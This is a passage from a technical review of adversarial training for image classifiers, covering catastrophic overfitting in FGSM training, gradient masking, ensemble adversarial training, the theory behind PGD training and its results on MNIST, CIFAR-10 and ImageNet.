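The weight update does not steer the network away from the degenerate solution. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so the gradient with respect to θ has no term for how the perturbation changes with θ. Each update lowers the loss at the point the attack has just produced. If the update also weakens the attack, the training loss falls, and nothing in that loss pushes later updates to reverse the change.

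*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that early in training, FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does. A gap between the two attacks appears later, when the loss also becomes sharply curved near the images.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that the training loss changes little between a robust network and one that has lost its robustness. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at 8/255 and kept a running average of its weights. When the current weights lost their resistance to PGD, the averaged weights kept it. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM examples along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

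No barrier of higher loss separated the two sets of weights. Pan theorizes that random noise in the updates moves the network from one set to the other. But Pan also says that in plain FGSM training the weights drift in a consistent direction, so noise can't be the whole explanation there.

### A one-dimensional example

An invented example shows how a full-size step can miss what smaller steps find. Suppose an image has a single value, which the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

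$$L(\delta) = 1 + \sin(\pi\delta)$$

At δ = 0 the loss is 1 and its slope is π, so FGSM moves in the positive direction by the full budget, to δ = 1. The loss there is 1 + sin(π) = 1, so the attack has not increased it, although a linear approximation at δ = 0 gives 4.14.

An iterative attack with steps of 0.25 moves to δ = 0.25, where the loss is 1.71, and then to δ = 0.5, where the loss is 2. The attack stops there because the slope is zero, and 2 is the highest loss in the ball.

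This network has a single-step training loss of 1, the same as a network whose loss is 1 for every δ, but its worst-case loss is 2 instead of 1. Training on the image at δ = 1 gives no information about the loss at δ = 0.5.

Real networks can behave in much the same way. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) took CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly both when clean and after a full FGSM step, and tested 100 points along the path between the two. When the network lost its resistance to PGD during training, it misclassified many of these images over a stretch in the middle of the path.

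Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, likewise found that small FGSM steps became more effective than full ones. They also trained networks on a one-round version of DeepFool, an attack that chooses its own step length. Those networks lost their robustness too, but larger steps still did more harm to them, and the attack had started to produce steps that were too short. A training attack can therefore become useless by undershooting as well as by overshooting.

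### Measurements on the ImageNet network

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with step l.l. examples. For 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after a step l.l. attack with the loss after an iterative attack, which they used to estimate the unknown maximum loss. They called the ratio of the two losses the approximation ratio. They also measured the cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

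| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on step l.l. |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine with a multi-step perturbation | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The ratio is the share of the optimum that the attack reaches, so a lower value means a weaker attack. The paper's phrase "within 19%" of the optimum wrongly suggests that the attack is nearly perfect. The true ratios may be lower than reported, because the iterative attack can also miss the maximum.

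Even on the ordinary network the ratio is only 19%, partly because step l.l. targets the least likely class and raises the loss for the true label only indirectly. The attack still causes a 69.6% error rate, since an image can be misclassified long before its loss reaches the maximum. The drop from 19% to 7% is therefore more informative than either value alone.

The cosines are easier to interpret as the share of pixel values that both perturbations move in the same direction. If both moved every value by the full ε, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that 56.5% of the values moved in the same direction. A cosine of 0.02 would mean 51%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

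The average gradient norm rose by 70%, so the loss had not just become flat around the images. A flat loss would also make a single-step attack fail, and if it were flat across the whole ball, the network would be truly robust. The trained network's loss is instead steeper at the clean image, yet a full step in the direction of the gradient increases the loss less. The slope must therefore change a lot within the ball.

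This is gradient masking, a term that *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses for any defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attacker, whether the gradient is too small, too noisy or points the wrong way. Some defences mask gradients by design, such as by adding a step with no derivative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes these from single-step training, where the masking develops unintentionally during training.

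A search for harmful directions close to the gradient supports this account. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues tried up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations, each aligned as closely with the gradient as possible. For about 80% of the images, no perturbation fooled the adversarially trained network at budgets of 10 and 16 pixel levels. For most of the other images, at least 90 perturbations fooled it.

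The approximation ratio also fell on MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues trained five networks with FGSM at ε = 0.3, using the predicted label to avoid label leaking. The ratio started between 17% and 49% and ended between 0% and 16%. A fully connected network whose loss stayed close to linear had the highest final ratio, 16%. Randomly dropping input pixels during training also helped one design, which ended at 8% instead of 1%, probably because the dropout made the perturbations more varied. It did little for the other designs.

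### A random step before the gradient

If the gradient is misleading only very close to the clean image, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues did this by spending part of the budget, α, on a random step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

The attack first moves each pixel value up or down by α at random. It then uses the rest of the budget for an ordinary FGSM step from the new point, so it still computes only one gradient and never changes a pixel by more than ε. The same random step can precede step l.l., the single-step attack that targets the least likely class.

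The table gives top-1 error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/256, with half the budget used for the random step. The last column shows results for a two-step iterative least-likely-class attack, which needs two gradients.

| Network | Step l.l. | Random step, then step l.l. | Two-step iter. l.l. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, ordinary | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
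| Inception v3, adversarial | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 has an error rate of 22.0% on clean images, so step l.l. raises it by less than five percentage points. With the random step, the attack causes the network to misclassify more than half of the images it classifies correctly when clean. The random step also raises the error rate of ordinary networks under attack, but by only 6 to 10 points, compared with 38 here.

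On this network, the random-step attack even beats the two-step iterative attack. Both take two steps of the same size, but the iterative attack uses the gradient at the clean image for its first step, while the random-step attack moves in a random direction. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradient there is worse than a random direction. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, however, the iterative attack remains stronger.

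Another invented example shows how a random step can be better. Let the loss rise with slope 1 everywhere except within 0.1 of the clean image, where it falls with slope −1:

$$L(\delta) = \begin{cases} 1.2+\delta & \text{if } \delta < -0.1 \\ 1-\delta & \text{if } -0.1 \le \delta \le 0.1 \\ 0.8+\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

With a budget of 1, FGSM follows the slope at zero to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.2, well below the clean loss of 1. An attack with two steps of 0.5 moves to −0.5, where the slope has reversed, and then returns to zero. An attack that takes its first step of 0.5 in a random direction moves either to 0.5 and then to 1, where the loss is 1.8, or to −0.5 and then back to zero. Its average loss is 1.4, the highest of the three attacks.

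#### Training on the random-step attack

Training on this stronger single-step attack still left an MNIST network vulnerable to iterative attacks. After Tramèr and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs, the network classified more than 90% of random-step examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

Wong and colleagues later repeated this training on MNIST with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so some runs worked far better than others. Wong and colleagues suggest that the training examples were not varied enough. When the random step and the gradient step are both ε/2, they either add up or cancel, so the network trains only on pixel changes of −ε, 0 or +ε (apart from clipping to the valid range).

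With a sine loss of twice the frequency, L(δ) = 1 + sin(2πδ), and a budget of 1, the random step lands at 0.5 or −0.5. The slope is negative at both points, so the gradient step leads to 0 or −1. The loss is 1 at either endpoint, so training on this attack would miss the loss of 2 at δ = 0.25. Wong and colleagues instead started from a uniformly random point in the ball and took a full-size step, which gave 86.21% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.75 points.

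### Transferred attacks

An attacker can also avoid the misleading gradient by computing the perturbation on another network. Tramèr and colleagues computed step l.l. examples on four other networks and tested them on the adversarially trained Inception v3. These examples caused error rates of 35.2% to 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for examples computed on the network itself. For the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the transferred examples caused error rates of 25.7% to 31.0%, compared with 21.4%.

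A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, because a white-box attacker could also use the transferred examples. If it does worse, it is a poor attack on that network, and the error rate it produces is a poor measure of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommend testing defences with both kinds of attack.

The transfers also show that single-step training made the single-step attack itself weaker. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the single-step examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those computed on the adversarially trained one. Na and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network had 16.2% accuracy on FGSM examples from another ordinary network and 31.6% on those from a network trained with step l.l. If the trained networks had only memorised what single-step perturbations look like, their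 own single-step examples should still have fooled other networks as well as before.

Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate solution exists because the network's own weights determine the training attack. Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the adversarial examples from other networks, whose weights stay fixed. They called the method ensemble adversarial training:

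1. Train one or more ordinary networks and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, choose at random either the network in training or one of the frozen networks.
3. Compute step l.l. examples on the chosen network for half of the images, and put them in place of the originals.
4. Update the weights of the network in training on the whole batch.

The network being trained cannot weaken the frozen networks' examples, so it has to classify them correctly to lower its loss on them. Computing the frozen networks' gradients once in advance can also reduce the average computation per batch below that of ordinary single-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues didn't do this, and had to use smaller batches to fit all the networks in memory. Their Inception v3 networks needed 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for the one Kurakin and colleagues trained.

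To measure black-box robustness, they computed five kinds of attack on each of three networks that were not used in training, and on the three combined. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate caused by any of these 20 attacks.

| Network and training | Clean error | White-box step l.l. | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
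| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training reduced the worst black-box error of Inception v3 from 40.8% to 34.0% with two frozen networks and 33.4% with three. Clean error rose by about two points, and the worst transferred attack added about 10 points to it instead of 19. The third frozen network hardly helped, which suggests that separating the attack from the network being trained matters more than the variety of examples.

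Adding a third frozen network did raise the white-box single-step error, from 30.0% to 43.3%, even though the share of adversarial examples that came from the network itself fell from a third to a quarter. The higher error partly reflects less misleading gradients, since the approximation ratio rose from 7% to 13% with two frozen networks and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%.

On MNIST the gains were less consistent. One convolutional network's worst black-box error fell from 29.3% to 17.2% with a single frozen network, but the fully connected network's rose from 32.5% to 38.6%.

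#### White-box iterative attacks

Ensemble training did not protect against white-box iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report error rates similar to those of the original adversarially trained Inception v3, which the iterative least-likely-class attack fooled almost every time at ε = 16. The random-step attack also remained about as effective as before.

Better gradients don't make a network robust. Training on perturbations from the frozen networks teaches it to resist attacks on weaknesses common to many networks. An iterative attack on the finished network can search for weaknesses specific to that network's weights, which examples from other networks would rarely expose.

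Na and colleagues proposed a variant, cascade adversarial training, that trains a network on iterative adversarial examples generated from another network already trained against single-step attacks. It improved accuracy under iterative attacks but reduced accuracy under single-step attacks.

#### Stronger transferred attacks

Tramèr and colleagues aimed mainly at black-box robustness, and their theoretical guarantee covers only that. It bounds the error under a future transferred attack if that attack is, on average, not much stronger than those used in training. Their Inception ResNet v2 finished first of 70 entries in the opening round of the 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, scoring 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images.

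Stronger attacks soon followed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes one that fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks on 62.76% and 58.11% of images at a budget of 16, although the team that developed it had held both networks out. The team did have access to the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, so it could look for weaknesses that networks trained this way share.

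*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used an attack that takes ten steps against four undefended networks at once. At each step, the attack randomly resizes and pads the image, smooths the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on the exact position of each pixel, and adds momentum from earlier steps. At a budget of 16, the resulting images caused error rates of 84.8% and 82.7% on the ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks and 78.0% on Inception ResNet v2. FGSM examples from the same four undefended networks caused error rates of only 27.5%, 23.7% and 13.4%.

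In the 2017 tests by Tramèr and colleagues, FGSM was the strongest transferred attack, and iterative examples transferred poorly. The low black-box error rates they measured therefore depended on the attacks available at the time, much as the earlier white-box results had depended on attacks that used a single gradient.

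## Training against projected gradient descent

Single-step training fails because the network can weaken the attack it trains on. Mądry and colleagues used an attack that is much harder to weaken. For each batch, they ran PGD from a random point in the ball around each image, then updated the weights on the resulting images with their original labels.

Updating the weights against a perturbation doesn't obviously make progress on the min-max problem, because that perturbation was the worst one for the old weights, and a different one may be worse for the new weights.

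### Danskin's theorem

A theorem published by Danskin in 1967 gives conditions under which the procedure is sound. For a single image, let g(θ, δ) be the loss at x + δ, and let φ(θ) be the highest value of g over the set 𝒮 of allowed perturbations. The theorem assumes that 𝒮 is compact, which holds for a ball of pixel changes, and that g has a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. The slope of φ in any direction h is then

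$$\phi'(\theta,h) = \max_{\delta\in\delta^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where δ*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one such perturbation, φ has an ordinary gradient:

$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

The training program can therefore find the worst perturbation, treat it as a constant, and compute the weight gradient as usual.

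Suppose a model has one weight θ and loss g = θδ − δ²/2, where the perturbation δ can have size at most 2. At θ = 1 the worst perturbation is δ = 1. The worst-case loss is φ = θ²/2 for θ near 1, so its slope at θ = 1 is 1. If we hold δ at 1, g becomes θ − 0.5, which also has slope 1. The slopes match because the loss is flat in δ at its peak, so the small shift in the worst perturbation when θ changes has almost no effect on the loss. FGSM would overshoot to δ = 2, where the slope with respect to θ is 2, making the weight update twice as large as it should be.

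### Where the assumptions fail

Two of the conditions don't hold for the networks Mądry and colleagues trained. These networks contain ReLU and max-pooling units, which have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have measure zero, so training practically never lands exactly on one. This addresses the gradient at a single point, but a weight update of finite size can still cross many kinks.

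The other condition is that the perturbation must be a true maximum, but PGD finds only local ones. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region 𝒮′ of the ball. The theorem then implies that the update lowers the worst-case loss against an attacker confined to 𝒮′. This guarantee is much weaker than the original claim, because the loss elsewhere in the ball may rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also states that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is solved inexactly, and relies instead on the good results of PGD training in practice.

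Mądry and colleagues also misapplied the theorem. Their corollary states that moving the weights against the gradient at any maximiser δ̄ lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is non-zero. Their proof shows only that moving *along* the gradient raises it. The two claims are equivalent for a smooth function, but a maximum over several perturbations can have a kink where the loss rises in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the update raises the worst-case loss however small the learning rate is.

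For example, suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 1). If PGD finds the first, the update moves the weights in the direction (−1, 0). This lowers the first loss at rate 1 but raises the second at the same rate, so the maximum rises. Moving against the mixture 0.6a + 0.4b = (0.2, 0.4) would instead lower both losses at rate 0.2.

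*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a training method proposed by Latorre and colleagues that collects several adversarial examples for the current weights, computes the gradient at each, and finds the combination that gives the steepest descent. But ordinary PGD training still performed better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and the theory doesn't explain why.

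Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem at ordinary step sizes. If the second loss in the example starts 0.01 below the first, any step longer than 0.01 raises the maximum. Averaging over a batch probably helps, because the errors for different images may point in different directions.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of the theorem that allows several perturbations to tie for the highest loss but requires the loss to be convex in the parameters. The gradient at any of these perturbations is then a subgradient, a generalised slope at a kink. Steps against a subgradient may briefly raise a convex function, but they still approach its minimum if they are suitably small. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so this gives no guarantee for adversarial training.

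Later theory has narrowed the gap only in special cases. Mianjy and Arora prove in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that PGD training converges for two-layer networks of any width, but they assume linearly separable data and give the attacker a modified loss. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that if attacker and defender take turns best responding to each other, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier and though a stable, robust solution exists.

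The practical evidence is better than the theory. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Establishing robustness also requires evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum of the loss, because single-step training lowers its own training loss too.

### What 100,000 restarts found

The loss of a deep network is not concave in the input, so one would expect PGD to get stuck at poor local maxima. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same images, starting from uniformly random points in the ball and continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on both datasets. For a handful of test images, they used 100,000 starting points per image.

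The loss rose in much the same way from every starting point and levelled off after a few steps. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and the angle between the perturbations was close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An image therefore has a great many distinct harmful perturbations, and it hardly matters which one PGD finds.

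Some of these perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, and the correlation with that gradient weakened as perturbations grew. A single-step attack uses only this gradient, so it would miss such perturbations.

If a better maximum were reachable from as little as 0.003% of the starting points, 100,000 random starts would have found it with about 95% probability. This is strong evidence, but only for the few images tested. It also does not rule out maxima that PGD cannot reach from any starting point, for example because the gradient leads away from them. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima may exist.

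The study found many distant maxima with nearly equal losses. Such near-ties can make an update raise the worst-case loss, which is the problem with Danskin's theorem. The similarity in losses that makes the inner problem manageable may therefore make the outer problem harder.

### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues inferred from the restart experiments that no first-order attack would find much higher losses than PGD does, and they call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a network that resists PGD would resist all first-order attacks, and a defender would no longer have to train against each new one.

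Mądry and colleagues present this as a conjecture. They compare it to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing time. Cryptographers state exactly what such an attacker can do and often reduce a system's security to a well-studied hard problem. The first-order conjecture has no comparable foundation, because nobody has shown that finding a better maximum is hard.

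Mądry and colleagues extend the inference to transfer attacks, since an attacker without the network's gradients has less information than one with them. That reasoning fails when the gradients are misleading. Tramèr and colleagues found this in networks trained on single-step attacks, where transferred examples caused more errors than the white-box attack. The reasoning is sounder if PGD comes close to the maximum loss within the perturbation budget.

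Early evidence favoured training against projected gradient descent (PGD). Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, built on PGD training because it was the only defence that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, after breaking several others, said they could not break. Later attacks lowered the measured accuracy of PGD-trained networks, but not to zero.

### Results on MNIST

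Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3. They then trained it against PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 at the same budget and tested it with a range of attacks. When an attack uses restarts, an image counts as correctly classified only if every attempt of the attack fails.

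| Attack on the PGD-trained network | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| PGD with a target class | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD transferred from a second PGD-trained copy | 100 | 20 | 95.7% |
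| FGSM transferred from a different architecture | 1 | – | 95.4% |

The network still classified 89.3% of the digits correctly under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Changing the loss function or the source network never reduced accuracy more than plain white-box PGD with enough steps and restarts. That fits the conjecture, although most of the alternatives in the table are very similar to PGD.

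With 40 steps, twenty restarts lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, even though losses in the restart experiments were very similar from every starting point. Both results can hold because a small difference in loss decides whether the network misclassifies an image close to the boundary between two classes. "PGD" therefore covers attacks of different strengths, and a network that resists a short run from one starting point may not resist a long run from many.

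### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared training without an attack, training with FGSM, and training with PGD. They used a simple ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. Both attacks had a budget of 8 pixel levels, and PGD took 7 steps of 2 levels each.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM after a small random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
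| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues call this significant but "still far from satisfactory". The network had trained against 7-step attacks, and lengthening the attack to 20 steps lowered its accuracy by only 4.2 points. A 30-step attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss left accuracy at 46.8%, slightly higher than under 20-step PGD.

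The FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD and were less robust to it than the ordinary networks. They were also more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, an effect called label leaking. Adding a random step to FGSM did not expose the problem here, although the same idea had exposed it in the adversarially trained Inception v3. Tests with only these two single-step attacks would have put the wide FGSM-trained network's robust accuracy at about 95%.

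The difference between FGSM and PGD training is just as clear under transfer attacks. PGD examples computed on one wide FGSM-trained network reduced the accuracy of a second, independently initialised one to 0.0%. The wide PGD-trained network kept at least 64.2% accuracy against PGD examples computed on a separate copy of any of the six networks in the table. Its accuracy was lowest against examples from another wide PGD-trained network and about 86% against those from ordinary networks.

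#### FGSM at small budgets

FGSM training failed completely only at large budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is smaller, the loss is often close enough to linear throughout the ball for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. FGSM is then a reasonable attack to train with, and it takes far less computation. How small ε has to be depends on the dataset and the network, and training can itself make the loss more curved.

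### Network capacity

A network may need more capacity to classify images robustly than to classify only unperturbed images. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points in a plane that a straight line can separate. If each point becomes a small square, the shape of an ℓ∞ ball in two dimensions, the line may cut through some squares, and the boundary then has to bend around them.

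To test this on MNIST, they started with a network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 fully connected units, and repeatedly doubled its size. They trained each version on clean, FGSM and PGD examples at ε = 0.3. As the networks grew, the training loss on PGD examples fell. Larger networks were also somewhat more robust to single-step attacks even with ordinary training, especially when the perturbation budget was small. On CIFAR-10, widening the network with ordinary training raised its accuracy under FGSM from 27.5% to 32.7%.

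After PGD training, the smallest MNIST networks predicted the same class for every image, which is a sensible solution to the min-max problem if a network can't do better. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and no attacker can raise it. A small network whose output depends on the image may have a worst-case loss above 2.30, in which case training favours a constant output.

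The CIFAR-10 results are less clear evidence that robustness needs capacity. Making the layers ten times as wide, which gives most of them about a hundred times as many weights, raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points. The wide network was slightly less robust by the measure that Kurakin and colleagues used, accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, which fell from 0.55 to 0.52. The extra capacity mostly reduced how much clean accuracy the network lost to adversarial training.

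### Whether MNIST is a special case

Robust accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, although the MNIST budget was nearly ten times as large. Tramèr and colleagues argue that MNIST has an easy solution that other datasets lack. In an average MNIST image, more than 80% of the pixels are exactly black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. If one rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, a perturbation of up to 0.3 can change the rounded value of only those 6%, or about 47 of the 784 pixels.

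Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding step to an ordinary network, without adversarial training. An iterative white-box attack caused an error rate of at most 11.4%, close to the 10.7% that the strongest attack caused on Mądry and colleagues' network. The comparison may make rounding look more robust than it is, because a rounding step has zero gradient almost everywhere and can easily make a gradient attack fail. But the pixel count doesn't depend on any attack, and it shows that the attacker has much less room than a budget of 0.3 suggests.

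Mądry and colleagues inspected their network and found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β), which is zero for any pixel below β/α. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, a black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 still gives zero. The rest of the network therefore receives three copies of the image, each cut off at a different brightness. The output layer also had unequal biases, which may make the network less likely to predict the classes that are easiest to attack.

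The network had thus learned thresholding through adversarial training. However, when Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand and trained it without adversarial examples, PGD fooled it on every test image. This seems to conflict with the result for rounding. The results may differ because rounding restores white pixels as well as black ones, whereas a ReLU filter still passes on any change to a pixel above its threshold.

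The protection was also narrow. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees and then ran an iterative attack, accuracy fell to 65% for both the network with rounding and the PGD-trained network. The rotation alone caused less than 5% error. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50% for both networks.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that results on MNIST do not always carry over to harder tasks, and suggested that this may be why white-box robustness was difficult to achieve on ImageNet. The objection is convincing for the MNIST figure, but it doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs have no such gap between black and white. The lower CIFAR-10 figure is therefore the better measure of what PGD training achieved.

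### Why iterative training failed in 2016

A year before Mądry and colleagues' work, Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from training on iterative adversarial examples and suspected that their network was too small. Their experiment differed from Mądry and colleagues' in many ways, and later ImageNet experiments help show which of these differences mattered.

Kannan and colleagues were the first to apply PGD training to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, the same network Kurakin and colleagues used, for about six days on 53 graphics processors (three of them backups). They trained on both clean and PGD images because this gave better results in their tests. Xie and Yuille later trained ResNet-152 on PGD images alone.

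| Experiment | Network | Budget | Random start | Clean images in training | Accuracy under iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | Inception v3 | up to 16 | no | half | no useful gain |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | small convolutional | 76.5 | yes | none | 89.3% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | wide ResNet | 8 | yes | none | 45.8% |
| Kannan and colleagues, ImageNet | Inception v3 | 16 | yes | half | 3.9% |
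| Xie and Yuille, ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 16 | for 80% of images | none | 39.2% |

Kurakin and colleagues describe their iterative experiment in only a few sentences, so the first row is based on the assumption that they kept the batch mixture and budgets from their single-step training. The accuracies come from attacks of different strength, and the ImageNet attacks are meant to produce a chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

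Kannan and colleagues consider the random start the important difference because it makes the training attack stronger, but their own result suggests that it isn't enough. With a random start but the same network and a similar batch mixture, they reached 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for single-step training and 0.7% for ordinary training.

A larger network doesn't seem to be enough either. After ten-step training on batches that mixed clean and adversarial images, the much larger ResNet-152 reached only 3.2% accuracy, though under a far longer test attack. It reached 36.8% when trained without the clean images.

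Including clean images alongside adversarial ones in training does no harm on easier tasks. Kannan and colleagues included them on MNIST and measured 93.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD, the same as Mądry and colleagues had measured without them. On ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 16, batch normalisation seems to make them harmful.

The clearest test replaces batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately. With this change, Xie and Yuille kept the clean images in training and still got 39.0% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack, close to the 39.2% they got by removing them. Accuracy on clean images was 67.5% when they were kept and 62.3% when they were removed. Limited capacity can't explain this, since the network had the same depth and training images.

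Kurakin and colleagues had little reason to suspect that the clean images were the problem, because removing them had barely helped in single-step training. The large weight they gave clean images in the loss may have worsened the results. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with only the batch mixture changed, so the explanation is well supported but not certain.

### Later PGD training on ImageNet

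Kannan and colleagues reported a much higher accuracy, 27.9%, for a method they called adversarial logit pairing. It adds a penalty to the loss when the network gives different class scores to a clean image and its altered version. Most of this gain disappeared under longer attacks. A ResNet-101 that Xie and Yuille trained with the published settings had 38.1% accuracy under a 10-step attack but 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. An independent study they cite had found 0% accuracy.

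The number of attack steps used in training made the largest difference. On ResNet-152, raising it from 10 to 30 increased the accuracy of logit pairing under the 2,000-step attack from 3.3% to 23.0%, still far below the 39.2% from leaving out the clean images. Changing the optimiser or the learning rate schedule had little effect.

Xie and Yuille corrected a second problem with batch normalisation. In ordinary training, the statistics of each batch end up close to the stored averages that the network uses at test time, but in adversarial training some of the variances remained different. Training with the stored averages for the last 10 of the 110 epochs raised robust accuracy by another three points, from 39.2% to 42.2%, without extra computation.

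They also tested how much of the robustness depends on the convolutional filters. When they retrained only the normalisation layers of the network trained solely on PGD images, using clean images, its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, so the filters were still useful for ordinary recognition. When they retrained the normalisation layers of an ordinarily trained network on adversarial images, it had 0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. So although normalisation can prevent a network from becoming robust, correcting it can't make ordinary filters robust.

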